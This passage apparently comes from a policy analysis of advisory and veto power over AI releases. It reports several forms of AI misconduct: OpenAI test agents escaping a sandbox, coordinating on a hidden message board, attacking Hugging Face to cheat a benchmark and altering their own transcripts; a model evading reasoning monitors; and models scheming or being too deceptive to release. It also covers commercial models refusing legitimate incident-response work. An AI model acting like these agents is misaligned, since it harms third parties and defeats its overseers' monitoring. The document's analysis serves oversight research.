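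Apollo Research repeated the tests after the release, and its paper *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares the early and released versions on seven tasks. When the prompt simply gave the model a goal, or gave it none, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one. When the prompt included a statement that only the goal mattered, the rate did not change significantly. Even the improved rate was higher than that of any of Anthropic's Sonnet models, so Anthropic's belief that the final version was in line with its other models seems to have been too optimistic.

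Apollo is also unsure whether its advice was too cautious. Its scenarios were artificial, and it did not know how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards would be used with it. It now describes its advice as a "soft recommendation" against deploying the model before more investigation and safety training, and regrets that the original wording led to misunderstandings.

Only an adviser can make a soft recommendation. With a veto, Apollo would have had to block the model or let it through while knowing little about its training or safeguards. It might have blocked a version that Anthropic could have used safely for research, or decided that artificial tests were too weak a basis for a block and written no notable objection.

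Anthropic reviewed pilot use of Opus 4 inside and outside the company as part of its assessment, but it's unclear whether anyone was using the version Apollo had warned about.

### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cybersecurity work. It released a safer version in June. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Dianne Penn described that release to reporters as "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic's policy assigns such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so they probably made this one. It is not known whether the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or an outside tester pressed for the limits.

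OpenAI announced a delay of Astra on August 7, 2026, after its own tests raised the possibility of a Critical rating for cybersecurity. Management seems to have imposed the delay without an order from the board. The government did not order it either, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the announcement. The actual delay may have been shorter or longer than 27 days, because OpenAI had given no release date and had already slowed some research to improve security.

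The company used part of that time to isolate its training systems better and strengthen Astra's protections. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did.

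These are large improvements, but OpenAI compared Astra with an older model, not with Astra as it was on August 7, so we can't tell from the figures how much safer the delay made it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists a problem that the delay did not solve. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to commit certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI knew this and still judged the model safe enough. It is not publicly known whether anyone on its Safety Advisory Group disagreed.

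The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 was more drastic. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond users' requests without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Jain spoke for the company, but OpenAI did not reveal whether she, Altman or an internal group had made the decision, or whether anyone had argued for releasing the model.

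In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several researchers welcomed the cancellation. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such choices, so that they would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it strange that anyone was debating the matter. He also said OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

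A company can cancel a model for several reasons at once. A model that ignores its users' instructions is both dangerous and a poor product, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI gave up a profitable release for safety or dropped one that customers would have disliked.

### What a delay costs

A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, and its customers spend longer with an older model. Pausing training sets the company back further, because it also delays later models. In August, OpenAI held back a finished model and paused training. The large training run did not restart until August 28, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

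OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not pause. Anthropic insisted that month that it did not need to if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Both companies were preparing to go public, so a late model could have made OpenAI look slow to investors.

OpenAI called the delay expensive, and a rough calculation suggests why. Suppose two companies take turns having the best model for about 90 days each, and the lead is worth $10 million a day. If the rival keeps to its schedule, a 27-day delay takes away 30 per cent of a company's time in the lead and costs it $270 million.

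The delay could still be worth its cost to the public. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a cyberattack with Astra's help would cost $200 billion, the delay would break even by lowering the chance of such an attack by about 0.14 percentage points. The company would need a larger reduction to break even, because it would bear all of the lost sales but only part of the damage.

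Delay has a security drawback too, because the people who repair software also have to wait for a model that can find unknown flaws. Some of the benefit can still come before release. During its own testing, OpenAI watched Astra find and exploit two unknown flaws and began reporting them to the maintainers. It planned to give advanced cybersecurity access to a small group of testers after the launch, and to defenders more widely later.

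OpenAI warned that after the release, Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A company can shorten a delay by accepting more false alarms afterwards, which reduces its lost revenue but takes up more of its users' time.

Going ahead with a release can also hurt a company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. The company had recently lost its head of ethics and its previous head of safety systems, among others, and replacing such people can take longer than 27 days.

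Of these cases, the GPT-4o update is the one where a delay would have done by far the least harm. If OpenAI had held it for two weeks to test for sycophancy, users would have kept the previous version, which OpenAI restored a few days after the release anyway. They would have gone without some improvements to memory and more recent data. When a service already works, delaying a routine update does so little harm that even a vague objection may justify it.

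### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, a stronger power than any other objector here had. It dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

An independent review later found that OpenAI's directors had removed Sam Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety. They were not trying to stop a release, so this was not a failed safety veto. Helen Toner, one of the directors, also denied that a technological advance had frightened them. She blamed years of dishonesty by Altman, who she said had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. According to Fortune (2024), she said, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".

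The dispute did touch on safety reviews. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the GPT-4 test in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal. This can fit with the review's finding, because directors who learn that a model reached the public without the required approval may worry more about what else they haven't been told than about the model itself.

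A board that learns about a product from social media can't veto it, whatever its formal powers. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the board lacked epistemic access. The directors could not easily demand better information from a chief executive they no longer believed, and dismissing him was the most drastic remedy they had.

The employees and investors who reversed the board's decision had no formal say in it. They had effective authority over the board because staff were threatening to leave, investors were furious, and the company might soon have collapsed. Stronger wording in the company's rules would not have changed that.

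The reversed dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive is only weak evidence about vetoes over releases. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatens employees' jobs and the value of their shares, whereas few employees would revolt over a three-week delay to a product. A veto limited to releases might have held, or the same people might have resisted it more quietly. OpenAI's directors never tried to use one, and people involved still disagree about what happened during the week of the dismissal.

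### Which disputes become public

Every case here became known through some accident or choice, and it would have been easy to keep several of them quiet.

| Case | How it came out | What might have hidden it |
|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India | A former OpenAI employee spoke to a reporter | An agreement not to criticise the company |
| Axon's drone | The board's members resigned publicly | Members who stayed, or left without a statement |
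| GPT-4o | The fault was obvious within days and OpenAI explained it | A fault that users did not notice |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic printed Apollo's advice | A shorter system card |
| GPT-6 Astra's delay | OpenAI announced it | A release date that nobody outside knew |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation | The Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI confirmed it | Better-kept secrets |

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although he believed he could lose shares worth about $1.7 million, nearly everything he owned. After a public outcry, OpenAI said that it had never taken back shares on these grounds and would drop the clause. Employees who had signed before then had good reason not to disclose that the company had overridden an objection to a release.

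NZ Herald carried an early version of the New York Times article, and in that version Microsoft still disputes his claims. A reader who saw only that version would have had just his account and Microsoft's denial.

Objections that succeed in private are just as hard to see. A tester has little reason to publicize a problem that the developer fixes within days, and a board that gets its way in a private meeting leaves no public record. Zico Kolter has declined to say whether his committee at OpenAI has ever halted a release, so outsiders can't tell whether it has had any such successes.

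Both gaps can greatly distort the apparent rate of overrides. Suppose companies receive 100 objections, heed 60 and override 40, so the true override rate is 40 per cent. If ten of the overrides cause visible trouble and only three of the heeded objections become known, the public sees 13 cases and concludes that companies override 77 per cent of objections. If companies instead announce 20 of the heeded objections to advertise their restraint, while confidentiality agreements hide all but five of the overrides, the public sees 25 cases and concludes that companies override 20 per cent.

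Outsiders can also confirm more easily that an objector was right when the company overrode the objection than when the objection succeeded. Everyone could see what testers had sensed about the GPT-4o update because OpenAI released it, but nobody outside the company will learn whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have hurt anyone. Objections that companies overrode without any harm are the least visible, because neither the company nor the objector gains much by mentioning them. A collection of famous cases will therefore make objectors look more accurate than they are, and will seldom include the false alarms that a veto would have turned into delays.

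## The alerts that came before the Hugging Face intrusion

An alert during a test leaves a time-stamped record, while disputes over a release mostly happen in private. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 traced the incident back to May and listed the warnings OpenAI staff had received. None of these warnings could stop the agents unless a person decided to act.

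The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and left out some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks used a shared internal software service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

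In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

| Date | Warning | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None that OpenAI mentions |
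| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed an outage of the shared service | Staff took the service offline and made repairs; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | None that OpenAI mentions | None, while agents compromised Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
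| July 19 | The monitoring tool detected unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

### A sighting in May and an alert in June

OpenAI does not say which team noticed the agents in late May, whether that team told anyone senior, or whether it could have stopped the agents. The agents were probably in training, so stopping them would have interrupted an expensive run. Cutting the shared service off from the internet would have been cheaper, although agents needed the service to install software.

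Acting in May could have done more good than acting later. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that training began on June 11 for a new, "highly persistent" research model. That model had access to the message board during training and later drove most of the intrusion. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their limits.

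The staff who investigated the June 27 alert traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the shared service both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. They still advised that the run could continue. They seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, since OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on July 5.

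An alert about hacking is easy to dismiss during a hacking test. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of runs are dangerous, and that the alert goes off in 90 per cent of dangerous runs and 50 per cent of harmless ones. An alert then raises the chance that a run is dangerous from 5 per cent to only about 9 per cent. Pausing is still worthwhile if a dangerous run does more than about 11 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause.

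OpenAI gives no figure for what a pause in June would have cost, but the interruption in early July, which lasted about two days, is a reasonable guide. No launch date depended on the research model because OpenAI never planned to release it. After the intrusion, OpenAI shut down that model and others derived from it. The incident also contributed to OpenAI's two-week training pause around the time of GPT-6 Astra's delay. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). All this very probably cost OpenAI more than 11 times as much as a two-day pause would have, not counting the damage to Hugging Face.

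The staff on call could not have known any of that. Nor does OpenAI reveal how many similar alerts they had rightly dismissed.

### A pause that ended too early

Heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service late on July 4. After the alert on July 5, responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the flaw they had discovered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

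OpenAI blocked the agents for about two days, but this did not prevent the intrusion. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents got back on the internet by another route, and later that day they set up a new message board.

According to OpenAI, neither the message board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident, although one team had seen the board in May and responders had recognised it on June 27. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the messages. Someone who knew that agents were pooling their discoveries would have had good reason to doubt that closing one flaw was enough. Investigating further would have delayed the tests by perhaps a few more days.

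A veto does little good if someone lifts it before anyone understands the problem. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what evidence they asked for.

### The intrusion and the alert of July 19

Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related test.

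OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The responders had no warning to act on that weekend, so more authority would have made no difference.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI did not recognise its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data.

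OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents took control of a machine underneath the test environment and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. If OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for severe alerts had been in force, staff would have paused the tests about two hours before the agents read those secrets.

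On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the intrusion. According to Willison, this is how OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

### Why the earlier alerts did not stop the tests

Some people at OpenAI clearly had the power to stop the agents, since staff took a shared service offline on July 5 and stopped the tests on July 19. It is unknown whether the team that saw the agents in May had that power. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, and it is building tools to halt tests across the company. These measures suggest that not everyone knew who was in charge, that stopping was difficult, or both.

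People may also have had the power to order a stop and not used it. This explanation fits June 27 best, when staff looked into the alert and saw no need to stop. But OpenAI writes that they "advised" against stopping, so someone else may have made the final decision.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI mostly blames a lack of understanding, saying it did not yet grasp the broader implications of the message board and the internet access. This explanation fits the restart on July 7 well, and probably part of the decision on June 27. It is also the most comfortable explanation for the company, because it implies that nobody knowingly accepted the risk.

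Wijk and colleagues could not check this explanation because OpenAI's response was outside the scope of their investigation. Internal messages from June 27 would show whether anyone had argued for stopping the run. OpenAI's accounts also differ slightly. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the blog post from the same day that they "should have". The blog post does not mention the June 27 alert.

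Giving the on-call staff a veto would not have changed the outcome on June 27, since they did not want to stop the run. An automatic pause might have changed it, because staff would then have needed a reason to restart, and they had just discovered that agents were communicating through an unauthorised channel. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar to an automatic pause, but it covers only the most severe alerts, and staff might not have rated network scanning during a hacking test that highly.

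### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the agents. One of these safeguards, auto-review, uses a second model to check risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran it on records of the incident and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. The company also claims the reasoning monitors it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

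The claim about reasoning monitors concerns OpenAI's August system, not its July one. During its investigation, OpenAI used what it learned to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the August system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is not surprising and is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one.

OpenAI also does not report how many harmless agents the monitors would have flagged. The July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If 30,000 were harmless and the monitors flagged 1 per cent of them, the security team would have had 300 false alarms to sort through.

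Agents cannot react to the safeguard in a replay, but in the real incident they often looked for ways around obstacles, and some tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people, and OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors read.

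Even a timely page would have left the decision to the security team. The staff who investigated the June 27 alert understood much of what it meant and let the run continue, and their colleagues might have done the same in July.

OpenAI has one somewhat stronger result. It gave models ExploitGym tasks with the standing instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. These models could at least respond to the safeguard. But a hundredth of the 700 agents that joined the attack is still seven, and it took only one to find the first working Hugging Face credentials and share them. (This is a crude comparison, because a smaller group would also have had less help.)

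A live test would put new agents in a sealed copy of the environment, with the safeguards on and responders who did not know it was an exercise. It would show whether the responders stopped the run in time and how many false alarms they handled first. Outsiders cannot repeat the original test exactly because OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

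### Safeguards that blocked the responders

Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection system had uncovered the intrusion, and its staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but their requests contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

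The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they could run on their own computers. AI analysis let them do in hours what would usually take days, and running the model themselves kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face does not report how much time it lost to the refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm these false alarms did.

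Replacing the block with a warning would have let the responders carry on, but a real attacker could also have ignored the warning. The responders needed someone who could verify their identity and lift the block quickly, and Hugging Face mentions no such person.

The refusals soon became a political issue. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is built on open models, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that such models let defenders work "without asking anyone’s permission". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, argued that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese ones handle. Hugging Face, however, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

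Providers had recently come under pressure to strengthen their safeguards. In June, the Trump administration blocked the distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Losing sales because of weak safeguards gives a company good reason to accept more false alarms.

After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme for defenders, and OpenAI (2026) encouraged others to apply. Such a programme lets a provider decide whom to trust before an emergency, while it has time to check. It does not help a company that has not applied, and one provider's approval does not lift another's safeguards. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable self-hosted model before they need it.

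Hugging Face also changed its own alerts. According to noze, several of the company's security tools had detected signs of the intrusion, but the alerts were rated too low in severity and nobody connected them in time. A severe alert now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had done most of their work at Hugging Face over a weekend, and OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 also all came on a Saturday or Sunday.

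## How often recommendation-only bodies are followed

A few advisory bodies keep a full count of how often organisations follow their advice, which famous disputes can't show. One is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to remove or leave up content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta announced the Board in 2018 and pays for it through a trust.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has binding authority over individual posts and advisory authority over Meta's policies. Meta must restore a post if the Board rules that it should go back up, but when the Board recommends a change to Meta's rules or software, Meta only has to reply publicly within 60 days. The Board's review of its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, says Meta has kept both commitments. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by Board members Yoshino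 and Lemos (2026), reports more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations.

Meta has followed every Board decision on individual posts, but those decisions have limited effect. In 2024 the Board issued 65 decisions and received about 558,000 appeals, or roughly 8,600 for every decision. Restoring one post takes Meta almost no effort, and Meta can still rewrite the rule behind it. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, acknowledges in Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that it has "always been a little bit of a fiction" that single decisions mean very much.

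The recommendations could change far more, but how many Meta has followed depends on the definition. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives their status in August 2025. The Board's staff count a recommendation as carried out only if Meta has published proof. Meta's looser measure, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), counts every recommendation that the company has committed to implementing or is "exploring the feasibility of implementing".

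| What counts as followed | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption, with published proof | 60 of 315 | 19% |
| Full or partial adoption, with published proof | 107 of 315 | 34% |
| The same, plus work Meta reports or says it already does, without proof | 154 of 315 | 49% |
| The same, plus work in progress | 243 of 315 | 77% |
| Meta's own measure, December 2025 | Share of 326 | 80% |

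The Board's headline figure is 74 per cent of 317 recommendations, which doesn't quite match the rows in its own table. Meta had declined 46 recommendations and had omitted or reframed another 26, up from 16 in the previous annual report. The Board's five-year review states that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its recommendations, which is true only if unfinished and unproven work counts as implemented.

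Partial adoption can mean very little. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public list of its replies, defines "implementing in part" to mean that Meta agrees with the aim and has done, or will do, some related work. In the second half of 2025, Meta marked eight transparency recommendations as complete, all of which it had adopted only in part.

One of the eight recommendations was about researchers who had used CrowdTangle, an older tool for studying posts. The Board wanted Meta to give them access to the tool's replacement within three weeks. It would consider this done when Meta supplied a list of those researchers and showed that at least 75 per cent had got access in time. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, described improvements to its application process, and closed the matter. The Board had also asked Meta to survey researchers on whether the new tool was good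 enough. Meta closed that request too, without mentioning a survey in its answer.

The newest replies look similar. Meta dated 24 replies between January and early August 2026. It accepted four recommendations in full and 11 in part, refused two, was still assessing three, and claimed to be doing four already. Seven of the replies, all from May 8, dealt mainly with AI-generated or deceptive content, and Meta accepted none of those seven recommendations in full. It agreed in part to better detection tools and to invisible watermarks on the output of its own AI tools, but refused to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content.

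These percentages exclude decisions on which Meta never asked for advice. In January 2025 Meta loosened its hate speech rules, and Platformer reports that the announcement took the Board by surprise. The Board later recommended that Meta assess how the new rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and still listed the recommendation that way in August 2026. Meta counts replies like this towards the 80 per cent.

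### Twenty-two recommendations to OpenAI

OpenAI published a similar count in August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model. Before the release, its staff had retrained the larger model to find out whether an attacker could make it dangerous in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. They asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to look for weaknesses in the experiment.

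The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It acted on nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent, but on only two of the other ten. It published its reasons for declining three urgent ones:

- Reviewers wanted OpenAI to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little from doing it everywhere.
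- They suggested dropping ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, from the criteria for danger, because it reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it measured something the others missed, and ruled out broader changes to the criteria for this release.
- They proposed a comparison with closed models that would treat refusals to answer as failures. OpenAI's past tests had found that closed models seldom refused such questions, so it expected to learn little.

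These answers are reasonable. OpenAI declined eight less urgent recommendations without publishing its reasons, although it told METR why it had declined the ones METR made.

METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) provides a second count. METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI considered nine of them adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of seven suggestions for drawing out the model's full abilities, two of six for additional tests, and one of three requests for information. It did not adopt the single suggestion about safeguards.

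Some of this advice clearly improved the work. For example, when METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version because an earlier one had overestimated their performance.

METR had less success with an urgent request that OpenAI set clear criteria for rating a model "High" under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after the release, OpenAI disclosed that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not reveal what they were.

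OpenAI also limited the advice in advance. It asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights at all. A recommendation to wait three months would have been out of scope, so it could not have lowered the share of recommendations OpenAI followed. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and at OpenAI's request it removed from its account a comparison with an unpublished draft. METR states that its conclusions did not change.

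### Drug panels in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much longer record with advisers than Meta. Before deciding whether a company may sell a drug, the FDA can convene a panel of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote on a question such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. Researchers can compare a yes-or-no vote with a yes-or-no decision far more reliably than they can judge whether Meta has partly adopted a recommended policy.

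Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared 298 advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA had done by November 2022. The FDA's action matched the vote 88 per cent of the time. The FDA had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees supported and 20 of the 60 that they opposed. Half of those 20 approvals came more than 700 days after the vote, by which time new evidence may have changed the case for approval.

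An earlier study appears to contradict this. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) reports that the FDA departed from the panel's advice in 22 per cent of 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015. According to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, the FDA was stricter than the panel in 62 of these cases and more lenient in 21. It initially held back 48 new products that panels had supported, but later approved 29 of them.

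Whether the FDA looks stricter or more lenient than its advisory committees depends largely on when the researchers stopped counting. One year after the votes on new drugs, Daval and colleagues found 22 that the FDA had not approved despite a favourable vote and eight that it had approved despite an unfavourable one, so the FDA looked stricter. By November 2022 the figures were five and 20, and it looked more lenient. The FDA could produce both results simply by taking more than a year to approve some drugs.

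The best-known override came in June 2021, when the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Ten of the 11 members of its advisory panel had voted against the drug, and several resigned in protest, according to Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* (2022). One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues, said it might be the worst approval decision he could remember. The FDA published a rebuttal of the panel's view, though it seldom explains why it has overruled a negative vote, according to RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval*.

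The FDA has also consulted its panels less often. It held 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a panel fell from 55 per cent in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021. The agreement rate stayed high throughout because it includes only the questions the FDA chose to ask. These figures may not describe the FDA's current practice. A researcher interviewed for the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) described ad hoc committees with apparent conflicts of interest, and uncertainty about whose advice the agency was hearing.

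The 88 per cent figure would be a poor forecast of how often an AI company would follow its advisory body, even if nothing at the FDA had changed. The FDA doesn't sell the drugs it reviews, so it loses no revenue by following a vote against approval.

### What the percentages leave out

Advisers can raise their follow rate, the share of their recommendations that is accepted, by making easier requests. Consider a hypothetical company that accepts 95 per cent of easy requests and 10 per cent of hard ones. A board that makes 90 easy requests and ten hard ones has a follow rate of 86.5 per cent. If it makes 50 of each, the rate drops to 52.5 per cent, even though the company is just as willing to accept each kind of request and accepts five hard ones instead of one.

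The Oversight Board may have a motive for caution because Meta decides whether to keep funding it. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports the latest extension. Kate Klonick, a law professor who chronicled the Board's creation, told Platformer that the funding arrangement "limits their willingness to push back". Outsiders cannot see which recommendations members considered and dropped.

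A simple count also gives every recommendation the same weight. If a company accepts 100 warnings that each prevent $1 million of harm and ignores one that would have prevented $1 billion, it has followed 99 per cent of the advice but prevented only 9 per cent of the harm. In the FDA's record, the approval of aducanumab counts the same as a disagreement over the dosage instructions for acetaminophen, a common painkiller.

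Even a high rate of agreement may reflect little influence. The FDA eventually approved 78 per cent of the 207 new drugs in the comparison, and panels had supported 71 per cent. If the votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have agreed about 62 per cent of the time. The actual rate was much higher, at 88 per cent, but the panels and the agency study the same trials and could often reach the same answer separately. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA may arrange panels to favour the decision it wants.

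The way the FDA treats negative votes suggests that the panels have a narrower role. In RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations*, the health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter argues that the agency is really asking the panels, "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" On that reading, the FDA learns from a negative vote what to ask the manufacturer for next.

### Which advice gets followed

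The clearest common feature of the recommendations that were adopted is that they were easy for the recipient to carry out. OpenAI adopted most suggestions for improving an experiment it was already running, but few that required new experiments. The four recommendations that Meta accepted in full in 2026 were also modest: checking its training data for hateful uses of emojis, watching for such emojis around major sporting events, giving users a chance to reconsider a hateful post, and explaining how it avoids removing too much during awareness campaigns.

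Following a recommendation can limit a company's freedom of action as well as take money and time. Meta refused to explain how it weighs the factors that let a rule-breaking post stay up as newsworthy, and OpenAI kept its thresholds private. Either company could have published this information in a few pages, but critics could then have held it to what it wrote.

Companies do sometimes follow advice that is expensive to carry out. On the Board's advice, Meta ended its blanket ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to refer to people it classes as dangerous. The word had led to more removals than any other. The Board's data team later found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5 per cent. News events could explain part of that rise.

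Specific requests are easier to carry out, and METR could find most of its urgent ones reflected in OpenAI's published paper. It is also easier to see when they have not been met, as with the missing CrowdTangle list. A vague request may therefore be counted as followed more often than a specific one while changing less, because almost any related work will seem to satisfy it.

A duty to reply in writing doesn't guarantee agreement. Meta has such a duty and the FDA generally doesn't, yet the FDA follows its advisers more often. A written reply still helps because it gives the adviser something to challenge. METR learned of OpenAI's thresholds only because it questioned an earlier answer. In Citeline's *Advisory Committees*, public interest and industry groups ask the FDA to explain publicly why it has departed from a panel's advice.

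Publication probably helps too, but these three records can't show how much, because all of them are public. Measuring the effect would require a comparable count of the advice companies receive in private, including from evaluators who have no right to publish.

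## Experiments on warnings, blocks and human reviewers

Counting how often people accept advice doesn't show how often the advice was right. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a request they know is dangerous and recording how the reviewer responds. Several teams have done this with people who supervise AI agents, and others have given people AI advice they were free to overrule.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

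Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. They knew it as a coding study, and Claude Code asked their permission as it worked. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Every tester could refuse it, and 143 (13.6 per cent) did. Nothing dangerous ran when the others approved, because only the wording of the prompt had changed.

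Anthropic tested the classifier behind its "auto mode" on the same commands. The classifier is an AI model that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

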